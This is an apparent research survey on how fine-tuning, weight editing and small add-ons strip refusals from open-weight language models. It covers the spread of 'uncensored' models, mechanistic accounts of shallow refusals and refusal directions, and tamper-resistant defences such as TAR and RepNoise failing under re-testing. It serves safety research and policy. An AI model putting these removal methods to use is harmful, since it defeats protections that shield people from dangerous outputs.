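Later studies have confirmed that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals by accident, so better safety training since 2023 has evidently not solved the problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after training on school mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a repeat of part of the 2023 study, with the Dolly instructions and newer, mostly larger models. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.30 after fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.20 and Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.22, all well above their scores before fine-tuning.

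Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at the National Research Council of Canada found more mixed results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five ordinary datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests at several points during training. Harmfulness generally rose early on and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been at the start, and Qwen 3 4B, which had started out fairly harmful, had become safer. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was worse on average. The end of training is the natural point for comparison because the models were then generally at their best on the task they were learning, and a company would probably keep that version.

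This study and *RefusalGuard* both used Llama 3.1 8B and the same kind of mathematics problems but reached opposite conclusions. The disagreement must come from something other than the model or the subject, such as the training settings, when the researchers stopped training, or how they scored the answers. An earlier paper from the same institution supports this explanation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that seemingly inconsequential changes to the set-up produced surprisingly different safety results.

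Scoring is a particular weakness of this research. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions began to answer everything that way, including harmful requests. An automated judge, Llama Guard, classed many of these one-character replies as unsafe. Such replies contain no harmful help, so its verdicts reflected a loss of competence, not a loss of safety. The team also found that a judge of compliance and a judge of harmful content supported different conclusions about the same models. This can happen when a model responds to an alarming question with a warning and some general information, which one judge may count as compliance and the other as a safe answer.

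These problems make any single figure for accidental loss hard to trust, including those from 2023. They weaken the evidence on deliberate removal much less, because the changes there are far larger. In Lermen's study, a person also read all 886 of the altered model's answers to check for refusals that the automatic count had missed.

Accidental loss can also be hard to notice. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, examined five publicly available models that other developers had adapted for medicine, law or finance, three from Llama 2-Chat 7B and two from Gemma 2 9B. They first sent each model 100 plainly harmful requests of a general kind. The three Llama models complied with none of them and the medical Gemma model with one, while the financial Gemma model complied with 21. The team then tried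 harmful requests from each model's own field:

| Specialised model | Complied with general harmful requests | Complied with harmful requests in its own field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 71.8% |

A company that ran only the general test would have passed four of these five models and missed the weakness where its customers were most likely to encounter it. The figures do not measure how much of that weakness came from fine-tuning, because Chhabra and colleagues compared each specialised model with a repaired version of itself, not with the chat model it came from. Some of the original models may already have been poor at recognising, say, a harmful question about accounting.

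The repair worked well in some cases. Editing the weights without retraining cut the financial Gemma model's compliance in its own field from 71.8% to 7%. This is encouraging for developers who removed refusals by accident, but the repair doesn't address deliberate removal.

Many companies that adapt open-weight models probably don't run even the general test. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without affecting its performance at work. Staff who check only whether the model still does its job won't notice that its protections are weaker.

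### Refusals that proved harder to remove

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* also found that fine-tuning on the same everyday instructions did less damage when the three models had first been pruned, meaning that some of their weights had been removed. After fine-tuning, the pruned Llama 3.1 8B was 88% less harmful than the unpruned version, Qwen2.5 14B was 59% less harmful and Qwen2.5 32B was 32% less harmful. The protection was weakest in the largest model, but three models from two families can't show whether size was the reason. The experiment tested only accidental loss of safety behaviour, not deliberate attempts to restore harmful answers.

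Safeguards are less likely to hold against a determined person. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make this burdensome. The experiments above are consistent with that view but can't prove it for every possible safeguard. Most of the models tested had ordinary safety training, which their developers had not designed to withstand fine-tuning.

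### Fine-tuning a model that someone else hosts

Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through hosted fine-tuning, without access to its weights. A policy brief on this problem from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered some form of customer fine-tuning or had announced plans to.

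*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting open-weight models on the grounds that fine-tuning is the real weakness and hosted models share it, so limiting only who can download weights would not solve the problem. The premise is sound, since fine-tuning has the same effect on a model wherever it takes place. But the conclusion is too strong, because a provider has several opportunities to intervene that do not exist when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model in private.

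The provider can start by screening the training data. According to Microsoft's documentation, a training job on its Azure service fails if the uploaded examples contain harmful content above a set severity. In 2023 OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples in the Qi study. Better screening was already possible, because GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harm score when the team asked it to judge them. A drawback of screening is that the provider has to inspect honest customers' confidential data.

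A provider can also add safety examples to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, the best result was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. Both reduced rates are still well above those before fine-tuning, so this is a partial remedy. Someone who trains a downloaded model in private would leave the safety examples out.

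After training, the provider can test the new model before the customer can use it, as Microsoft does. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that harmful training data can look harmless and a harmful model can behave well in tests, so neither screening nor testing is conclusive. But the provider can still apply its usual filters and withdraw the model as soon as it finds a problem.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo result therefore shows that hosted fine-tuning can remove refusals when a provider's checks are weak, but it is poor evidence of what a customer could do today. Qi and colleagues informed OpenAI before they published, and expected it to add protections. OpenAI may also be phasing out the service. An August 2026 version of its *Model optimization* guide describes the fine-tuning workflow as moving into legacy documentation.

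### Why one skilled person is enough

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but they don't have to do it themselves. One person can alter a model and upload the result for everyone else to download. Sometimes a small add-on is enough. *Badllama 3* describes one of less than 100 megabytes that removes the refusals from a copy of the model that a user already has.

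Such models are easy to find. CBS News reported in October 2026 that a Hugging Face search for one term describing them returned more than 8,000 results. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the most detailed count. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately removed safety behaviour. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which need less memory and so run on cheaper computers.

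These counts refer to listings, and several listings can contain the same model in different formats, so 8,000 search results represent far fewer separate removals. 10a Labs also used an AI model to sort the listings, and some will be in the wrong category. Even so, the team counted at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published just one original. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025. The rate rose to about 338 a month after software became available that automated the work and lowered the already modest skill required.

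Sharing also makes the models hard to withdraw. People other than the original producers made most of the compressed copies and keep them under their own accounts, sometimes on other sites. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies remain. However, the copies shared by one of the most active redistributors have disappeared from the site since 10a Labs collected its data.

How people use these models is less clear. 10a Labs identified 1,643 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended one. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The largest group, at 37%, was general chatbots, and others were for security work, document processing or adult fiction. A project may have thousands of users or none, so these figures are evidence of interest and supply but only weak evidence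 of harm.

Hardware still limits access to the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B is expensive to run and even harder to alter. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight high-end processors, which were not enough for their standard tools, so they had to write separate software to fine-tune a compressed version. Most of the models people share are much smaller. In the 10a Labs count, 41% of all entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards.

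This limit matters because larger models are also more capable, and removing their refusals adds the most danger. But people with enough money can buy or rent the machines, or pay to use a model that someone else has already modified. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a model without refusals and sells access to it online, so its customers don't need hardware or skill.

Published measurements lag behind the strongest open-weight models. The largest model in the studies above is Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, and the leading open-weight models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. The Chinese developer Moonshot claims that one of them, its Kimi K3, outperforms some leading closed models in certain categories. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. If he is right, size has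 not protected the newest models either, but the existence of these versions does not show how many refusals they have lost or how much of the original models' ability they have kept.

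## Why does fine-tuning remove refusals and leave abilities intact?

The objective of fine-tuning, which is to lower the loss on the new examples, answers half of the question. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write the objective as:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

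$D$ is the set of new examples, each pairing a request $x$ with a sample answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens (words or pieces of words). The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y_t$, given the request and the answer so far. The minus sign and the logarithm turn this probability into a penalty, which is 0 for a probability of 1 and about 3 for a probability of 0.05. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalties over the examples, and $\min_\theta$ means that the goal of training is to find the weights with the lowest average.

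Every term in this formula refers to an example in $D$. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on a thousand contracts, the formula adds no penalty when the model stops refusing fraudsters, because none of the examples involves a refusal. The same weights produce both contracts and refusals, so a change that improves the contracts can weaken the refusals.

But the fine-tuning objective doesn't preserve the model's knowledge of chemistry either, so the objective explains why refusals can disappear, but not why they disappear so much more easily than abilities.

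### Teaching a subject and teaching when to use it

Pretraining gives a model knowledge that it uses in many contexts. Knowledge of chemistry, for example, helps it continue a textbook, a patent or a detective story. Safety training adds much less, because the model can already describe a fraud or write a polite refusal, since both occur in ordinary text. Safety training mostly changes which of the two is likely to follow a harmful request.

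Ten examples cannot contain much chemistry, but they can shift a choice between two kinds of reply that the model already knows how to write. Getting a model to use knowledge it has therefore takes far less training than teaching it the knowledge. (Some defences rely on this and try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether.)

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) tested a version of this asymmetry. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on sample answers and saved copies along the way. They then compared training an earlier copy forwards with training a later copy back towards its previous state. The loss was lower in the backward direction for every model and dataset they tested. They call this tendency to return to an earlier state "elasticity".

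*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a proposed explanation, that pretraining uses vastly more data than safety training and so influences the model's behaviour much more strongly. It also reports that, in the same experiments, models trained on more well-behaved examples did better at first but deteriorated faster under harmful fine-tuning. More safety training of the usual kind may therefore not make refusals more durable.

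A lower loss is only indirect evidence because it doesn't measure how many examples or how much money the reversal takes. The quantity of data is a very general explanation that doesn't identify what changes inside the model or in its answers.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi, who also led the 2023 experiments on fine-tuning, argues with colleagues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

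Refusals usually begin with the same few words. On the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study, Llama 2-Chat 7B began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The base versions of these models, which had no safety training, gave far fewer harmful answers when they had the opening of a refusal to continue. With "I apologize, but I cannot" as the opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Other openings left up to 16.4% of answers harmful. A base model continues the refusal because text that begins this way usually does. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect just by making such an opening likely.

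To check whether it does, the team compared the base and chat models at each position in an answer. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

$P(v)$ and $Q(v)$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model, respectively, give to $v$ as the next token, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the models agree exactly. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The per-token divergence is this value at each position, with both models continuing the same text.

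A made-up example with only two possible outcomes, refusing and complying, gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that at the first token the chat model refuses with probability 0.95 and the base model with probability 0.05:

$$0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.65 \text{ nats}$$

Now suppose that both models are well into a harmful answer, and the chance of turning back to a refusal is 0.60 for the chat model and 0.55 for the base model:

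$$0.60 \ln \frac{0.60}{0.55} + 0.40 \ln \frac{0.40}{0.45} \approx 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

The first divergence is about 500 times the second. In this example, safety training greatly changed the start of the answer and barely affected the rest.

The real models, Llama and Gemma, followed this pattern. When Qi and colleagues ran them through harmful answers to the 330 requests, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. They attribute this to how developers train models. People who write sample answers do not write ones that begin to explain a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful continuation for training to penalise.

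A safeguard that acts at the start of an answer can work very well until something changes how the answer begins. The probability of a harmful answer is roughly the probability that the model begins to comply times the probability that it then carries on. If these are 2% and 90%, the chance of a harmful answer is about 1.8%. If the first rises to 90% and the second stays the same, the chance rises to about 81%.

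Harmful fine-tuning has roughly this effect. When the team fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The early tokens had the highest penalties and produced the largest changes. This is expected, because the chat model gives a low probability to the first words of a compliant answer, and the objective penalises improbable tokens heavily. The later words, which carry the knowledge, are already fairly probable once the answer is under way, so training should change them less. This is probably part of why abilities survive.

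### Two repairs that test the explanation

If shallow training makes refusals fragile, deeper training should make them sturdier. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers to preserve the rest of its behaviour. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the rate at which the model continued with harmful content fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens in place, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

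This repair made the model less likely to lose its refusals accidentally during ordinary fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove them. This is a difficulty for the explanation, because deepening the refusals fixed the weakness that shallowness most directly predicts but not the one that matters most for open-weight models.

The second repair changes the fine-tuning objective. It multiplies each token's influence on the weights by a factor that shrinks as the new model moves away from the original:

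$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

$\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original chat model, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the limit is at position $t$. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $w_t$ is 1. If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.5, the team's setting of 2 for the second to fifth tokens reduces $w_t$ to about 0.02, and learning at that position almost stops. With their setting of 0.1 for the sixth token onwards, $w_t$ is still about 0.89.

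| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2-Chat 7B: harmful answers, usual → limited objective | Gemma 1.1 7B: harmful answers, usual → limited objective |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% → 4.6% | 81.6% → 1.9% |
| Identity-changing examples | 79.5% → 8.1% | 83.6% → 9.1% |
| Ordinary: dialogue summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 2.0% → 2.4% |
| Ordinary: school mathematics | 3.3% → 2.0% | 2.9% → 1.7% |

Protecting the first five tokens preserved most of the refusals. This is better evidence for the account than the divergence measurements, because the team changed the supposed cause and the effect also changed. In most cases the models still learned their ordinary tasks nearly as well, although Llama's math accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could impose this objective on its customers, but not on people who download a model.

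The effects of fine-tuning on ordinary data are harder to explain. Training on dialogue summarisation made Llama much less safe but had almost no effect on Gemma's safety, even though both models had shallow refusals.

### How general is shallowness?

Later work suggests that the depth of a model's refusals depends on how developers train it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, with a version that presents the pairs in a different order. The new order suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly over the whole answer. Between token positions 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

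*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The separation is faint at the words of the answer and strong at the special markers that normally introduce the model's turn. A model can therefore have a strong internal signal of harm deep into an answer and still continue writing it. Explaining this requires looking at how that signal affects the output.

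### A small part of the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. Researchers can often find a fixed pattern across these numbers, called a direction, that corresponds to a concept such as truth or politeness. The more closely the activity matches the pattern, the more strongly the concept is present.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activations. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later identified several related directions, which together form a cone-shaped region. On both accounts, refusal uses a very small part of a space with thousands of dimensions, so a change that disrupts it can leave almost everything else intact.

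Recognising harm appears to be separate from refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness signal led models to treat harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal tended to produce refusals without changing how the model classified the request. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed the harmfulness signal.

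*RefusalGuard* reports that after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 69% to 75% of harmful requests, depending on the test. But its answers still scored about 0.89 out of 1 on a measure of whether they acknowledged that the request was harmful. The model had largely stopped refusing, although it could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which refusals depend on.

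### What moves during fine-tuning

*RefusalGuard* also tracked the refusal region in Llama 3.1 8B over a run of what it calls standard fine-tuning:

| Measurement | Start of run | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| Match between activity on harmful requests and the refusal region | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Strength of the refusal signal, relative to the start | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Movement of the refusal region itself (0 means none) | 0.00 | 0.31 |
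| Interference: relative size of the part of training's changes that falls inside the region | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Harmful requests that succeed | 7% | 41% |

Harmful requests activated the refusal region less strongly as training went on, and the region shifted. One direction came to carry 53% of the remaining signal on average, up from 31%. These changes were greatest in the middle and later layers.

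These figures do not establish that ordinary fine-tuning shifts the same structure, though it plausibly does. The paper's account of this run does not specify the training data, and its other measurements of this kind come from training on the ten harmful examples. For clearly ordinary data, the paper reports only behaviour, with 33% to 38% of harmful requests succeeding after training on medical questions.

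Quantities that all change steadily during training will also correlate even if none of them causes the others. Better evidence again comes from an intervention. When the researchers penalised changes inside the refusal region and let the model change freely elsewhere, 12% of harmful requests succeeded at the end of the run, compared with 41% without the penalty. The model's score on useful tasks fell from 0.781 to 0.772. A model can evidently learn a task without changing the refusal region much, but the usual training objective does not penalise such changes.

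*RefusalGuard* describes the refusal structure as displaced and destabilised by fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues, who repaired models that had been fine-tuned for medicine, law and finance, conclude that fine-tuning preserves the structure. They compared Llama 2-Chat 7B with its medical version on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The original model's refusal direction still separated the two groups in the medical version, though less clearly, and the signal along it was about a quarter weaker. The loss came almost entirely from earlier layers passing on a weaker signal, rather than from changed weights at the layer they examined.

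The two papers' results are more similar than their wording suggests. Both describe a structure that fine-tuning weakens and shifts but does not destroy. The refusal signal lost 32% of its strength in one paper and about 25% in the other. A movement score of 0.31 means that the old and new refusal regions still overlap by 0.69 on the same scale.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the model's internal representation of safety intact but disrupts the "routing" that turns it into a refusal, mainly in late layers. It also disputes a popular explanation that refusals are lost because a few unusual training examples push the weights in the direction opposite to safety training. Such examples can cause the loss, but it also occurs without them.

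*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why harmless training affects the refusal structure at all. On this account, safety training depends on a few directions in weight space where small movements have large effects. The first steps of training on an unrelated task may avoid those directions, but the curvature of the task's loss gradually bends the path towards them. The paper proves that, under three conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time makes it 16 times as large.

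The measurements do not show such a sharp rise. In the run that *RefusalGuard* tracked, the success rate of harmful requests had risen by 4 percentage points at the first checkpoint, 10 points after twice as much training and 16 points after four times as much. This does not refute the theorem, because attack success is a different quantity from alignment loss. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness often rose early in ordinary fine-tuning and then fell, which is also hard to reconcile with a loss that keeps accelerating.

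### Can training bring refusals back?

If fine-tuning can stop refusals without erasing what produces them, further training might restore them. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* on five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They removed refusals by editing the weights directly, then gave the edited models routine further training. One set of copies had supervised fine-tuning, which uses sample answers and the objective given at the start of this section. Another had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate model scores each answer according to human preferences.

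| Stage | Average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Original models | 90% |
| After removal of refusals | 6% |
| After removal and supervised fine-tuning | 61% |
| After removal and RLHF | 7% |

Supervised fine-tuning restored much of the lost behaviour, though the rate ranged from 45% to 86% across models. The training data were a general collection of instructions and answers in which only about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, or about 260 in a set of 262,144 examples.

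Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, so the refusals must have returned by some other mechanism. Glass and colleagues did not identify that mechanism. One possibility they raise is that the models reused existing circuits, since they had already learned to refuse.

Glass and colleagues used different data and settings for supervised fine-tuning and RLHF and warn against comparing the two, so the difference in results does not show that RLHF is worse at restoring refusals. The RLHF runs had fewer steps and changed the weights more slowly. They also gave the models very few chances to learn to refuse, because RLHF can reward a refusal only if the model produces one, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies written refusals to imitate. By a rough estimate, the models received about 100 harmful prompts during RLHF, and at a refusal rate of 6% they would have produced about six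 refusals that could be rewarded.

The experiment suggests that refusal can be switched on and off. Models that had stopped refusing were still able to refuse, much as safety-trained models are still able to give harmful answers, and a few hundred examples in a large dataset restored much of the refusal behaviour. This complicates the claim that models revert towards pretraining, because these models moved towards whatever behaviour the latest examples reinforced.

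One of Glass and colleagues' results also conflicts with *RefusalGuard*. Both papers fine-tuned an unedited Llama 3.1 8B on OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions. Glass and colleagues found that the model's refusal rate rose from 96% to 99%, while *RefusalGuard* reports rates of only 61% to 66% after fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues updated all the weights, while *RefusalGuard* trained a small set of added ones. The two studies also used different test requests and scoring, and may have drawn different examples from OpenOrca. If the few refusals in OpenOrca were enough to preserve the behaviour in one study, it is unclear why they were not enough in the other.

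### How the explanations fit together

The first-few-tokens account and the internal account may well describe the same process. A model computes the first token of its answer from its internal activity at the end of the request. In the medical Llama model, Chhabra and colleagues found that their repair distinguished harmful from harmless requests most strongly at that point. A weaker refusal signal there would make "I cannot" less likely, and the rest of the answer would follow from the opening that replaced it. Nobody has yet traced this whole sequence through a single fine-tuning run.

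In both accounts, refusal depends on something small that training can change without rebuilding the model's knowledge. Neither account predicts which harmless dataset will damage which model. The first-few-tokens account also has difficulty explaining why the deepened model still lost its refusals after harmful fine-tuning. Researchers have not settled where the damage occurs under the internal account, since different papers point to early, middle and late layers. Abilities are not fully intact either, as Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did noticeably worse on open-ended trivia. The studies of internal structure do not explain that loss.

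Most of this evidence comes from models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, and some of the most detailed comes from Llama 2-Chat 7B, which dates from 2023. Experiments have confirmed that refusals can be removed from models of up to 405 billion parameters, and the point about the training objective holds at any size. The internal measurements are a less certain guide to large models. Glass and colleagues expect training to act similarly on large models but did not test this. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so their first tokens are no longer the first words of the reply. Measurements on older chat models cannot show whether these newer models' refusals depend on the opening of the reasoning, the opening of the answer or neither.

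## Can safeguards be built that survive fine-tuning?

Ordinary safety training does not survive fine-tuning, partly because it mainly changes how a model begins its answers. Researchers have looked for safeguards that change the weights more deeply, or that stop a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in the weights, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult, ideally about as difficult as acquiring the capability without the released model.

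Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker who can change the weights freely but won't spend a large fraction of what pretraining cost. They set this limit because anyone with that much money could train a model with no safeguards. The safeguard should hold against anyone with less money, and the model should still be useful. Without the usefulness requirement, overwriting the weights with random numbers would qualify as a safeguard, since it would also remove every dangerous ability.

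No safeguard can make a dangerous capability cost more to obtain than the cheapest way around the safeguard, which usually costs far less than pretraining a model. Someone who wants a model that knows virology can take one that already reads and reasons well and teach it the missing subject, or download a different model that never had the safeguard. Ordinary refusals can cost only a few dollars to remove, which is far below even that limit.

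### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

The method that Tamirisa and colleagues developed is called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts with an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text, so that the model can no longer answer questions about it. Then it rehearses the attack. In each of 750 rounds, the training program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, checks how much has come back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The objective is:

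$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the set $A$ of attacks used in training. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked model confidently predicts the next word of a dangerous text. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the unattacked model has become worse at harmless text. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

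The choice of tamper-resistance loss, $L_{\text{TR}}$, mattered a great deal. An older approach raised the attacker's training loss, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. Training the attacked model to be uncertain remained effective throughout the simulated attack.

The team tested TAR on Llama 3 8B against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. They measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work but harmless in themselves, on which guessing gives 25%. For comparison they included several unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge from a model that already has it. These are the results for the biology questions:

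| Safeguard | Biology score before fine-tuning | Average biology score after fine-tuning | Score on other subjects before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR also withstood fine-tuning in chemistry and computer security, where scores averaged 27.1% and 28.6% afterwards. However, it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects.

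A version of TAR that protected refusals did much worse. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model, and the TAR model was noticeably worse at conversation. This may be because this version leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and protects only its tendency to refuse.

In 2024, Rosati and colleagues introduced Representation Noising (RepNoise), which trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions and answers moves towards random noise at every layer. They reported that a version of Llama 2-Chat 7B trained this way still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could overcome this defence.

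### Testing the claims again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests of both defences on the models their developers had released. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed the defences could withstand, and both defences failed.

The original RepNoise test had no randomness, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran the same attack five times with random variation. In two of the three settings, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one after the same attack. TAR's developers had described two of three attacks as complete failures and the third as a partial success, with a biology score of around 45%. Over five runs of each attack, the most successful run scored above 60% for all three. An attacker can keep the run that worked, so a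 single result or an average is the wrong measure of a safeguard that has to stop a determined person.

Small changes in how the fine-tuning was set up made the attacks even more reliable. The team found that TAR had stopped some attacks because its model became unstable in the first few steps of fine-tuning. The defence had been disrupting training, and the developers had mistaken this for lasting protection when they tested it.

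Qi and colleagues also found a weakness that did not depend on fine-tuning. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test format, no better than guessing, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. TAR's developers then released a corrected model without this weakness, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, down from 74.4% for the original Llama, and 21.1% on programming, down from 54.7%. It also gave harmful answers to 18.8% of the requests from the 2023 fine-tuning study, up from 4.3%, apparently because the training that suppressed one kind of dangerous knowledge had weakened the model's ordinary refusals.

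Qi and colleagues suggest that developers specify what their safeguards can withstand, as makers of safes do. One common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a specified set of ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. This is a modest claim, but a buyer knows what it means and a tester can check it. Calling a model "resistant to fine-tuning" is a broader claim and harder to test, because it doesn't specify the attacker's skill, tools or time.

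Later work has tried to improve the tests. *TamperTest*, a framework for comparing models, measures safety and ability throughout a fine-tuning run instead of only before and after. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even a perfect fine-tuning test would be incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can interfere with it without training it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey by researchers from universities, companies and the UK AI Security Institute, finds that developers of these safeguards consistently claim more resistance to fine-tuning than others can confirm. Developers often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in outside tests the best methods last for several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

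Tamper-resistant training still has some value, because a safeguard that a careful expert can remove may survive a company's ordinary fine-tuning. Losing safeguards by accident during such fine-tuning is the problem that troubles most businesses. But tamper-resistant training does not justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

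The unlearning methods in the table above appear very effective before fine-tuning. RMU cut the biology score from 70.5% to 31.2% and hardly affected other subjects, but fine-tuning then restored about 86% of the lost biology score.

There are two possible explanations for why fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge. The knowledge may have stayed in the weights, and fine-tuning made it accessible again. Or unlearning may have worked, and the model learned the subject again from the attacker's data. Both can produce the same test score, so an experiment to distinguish them has to fine-tune the model on data that could not have taught it the subject.

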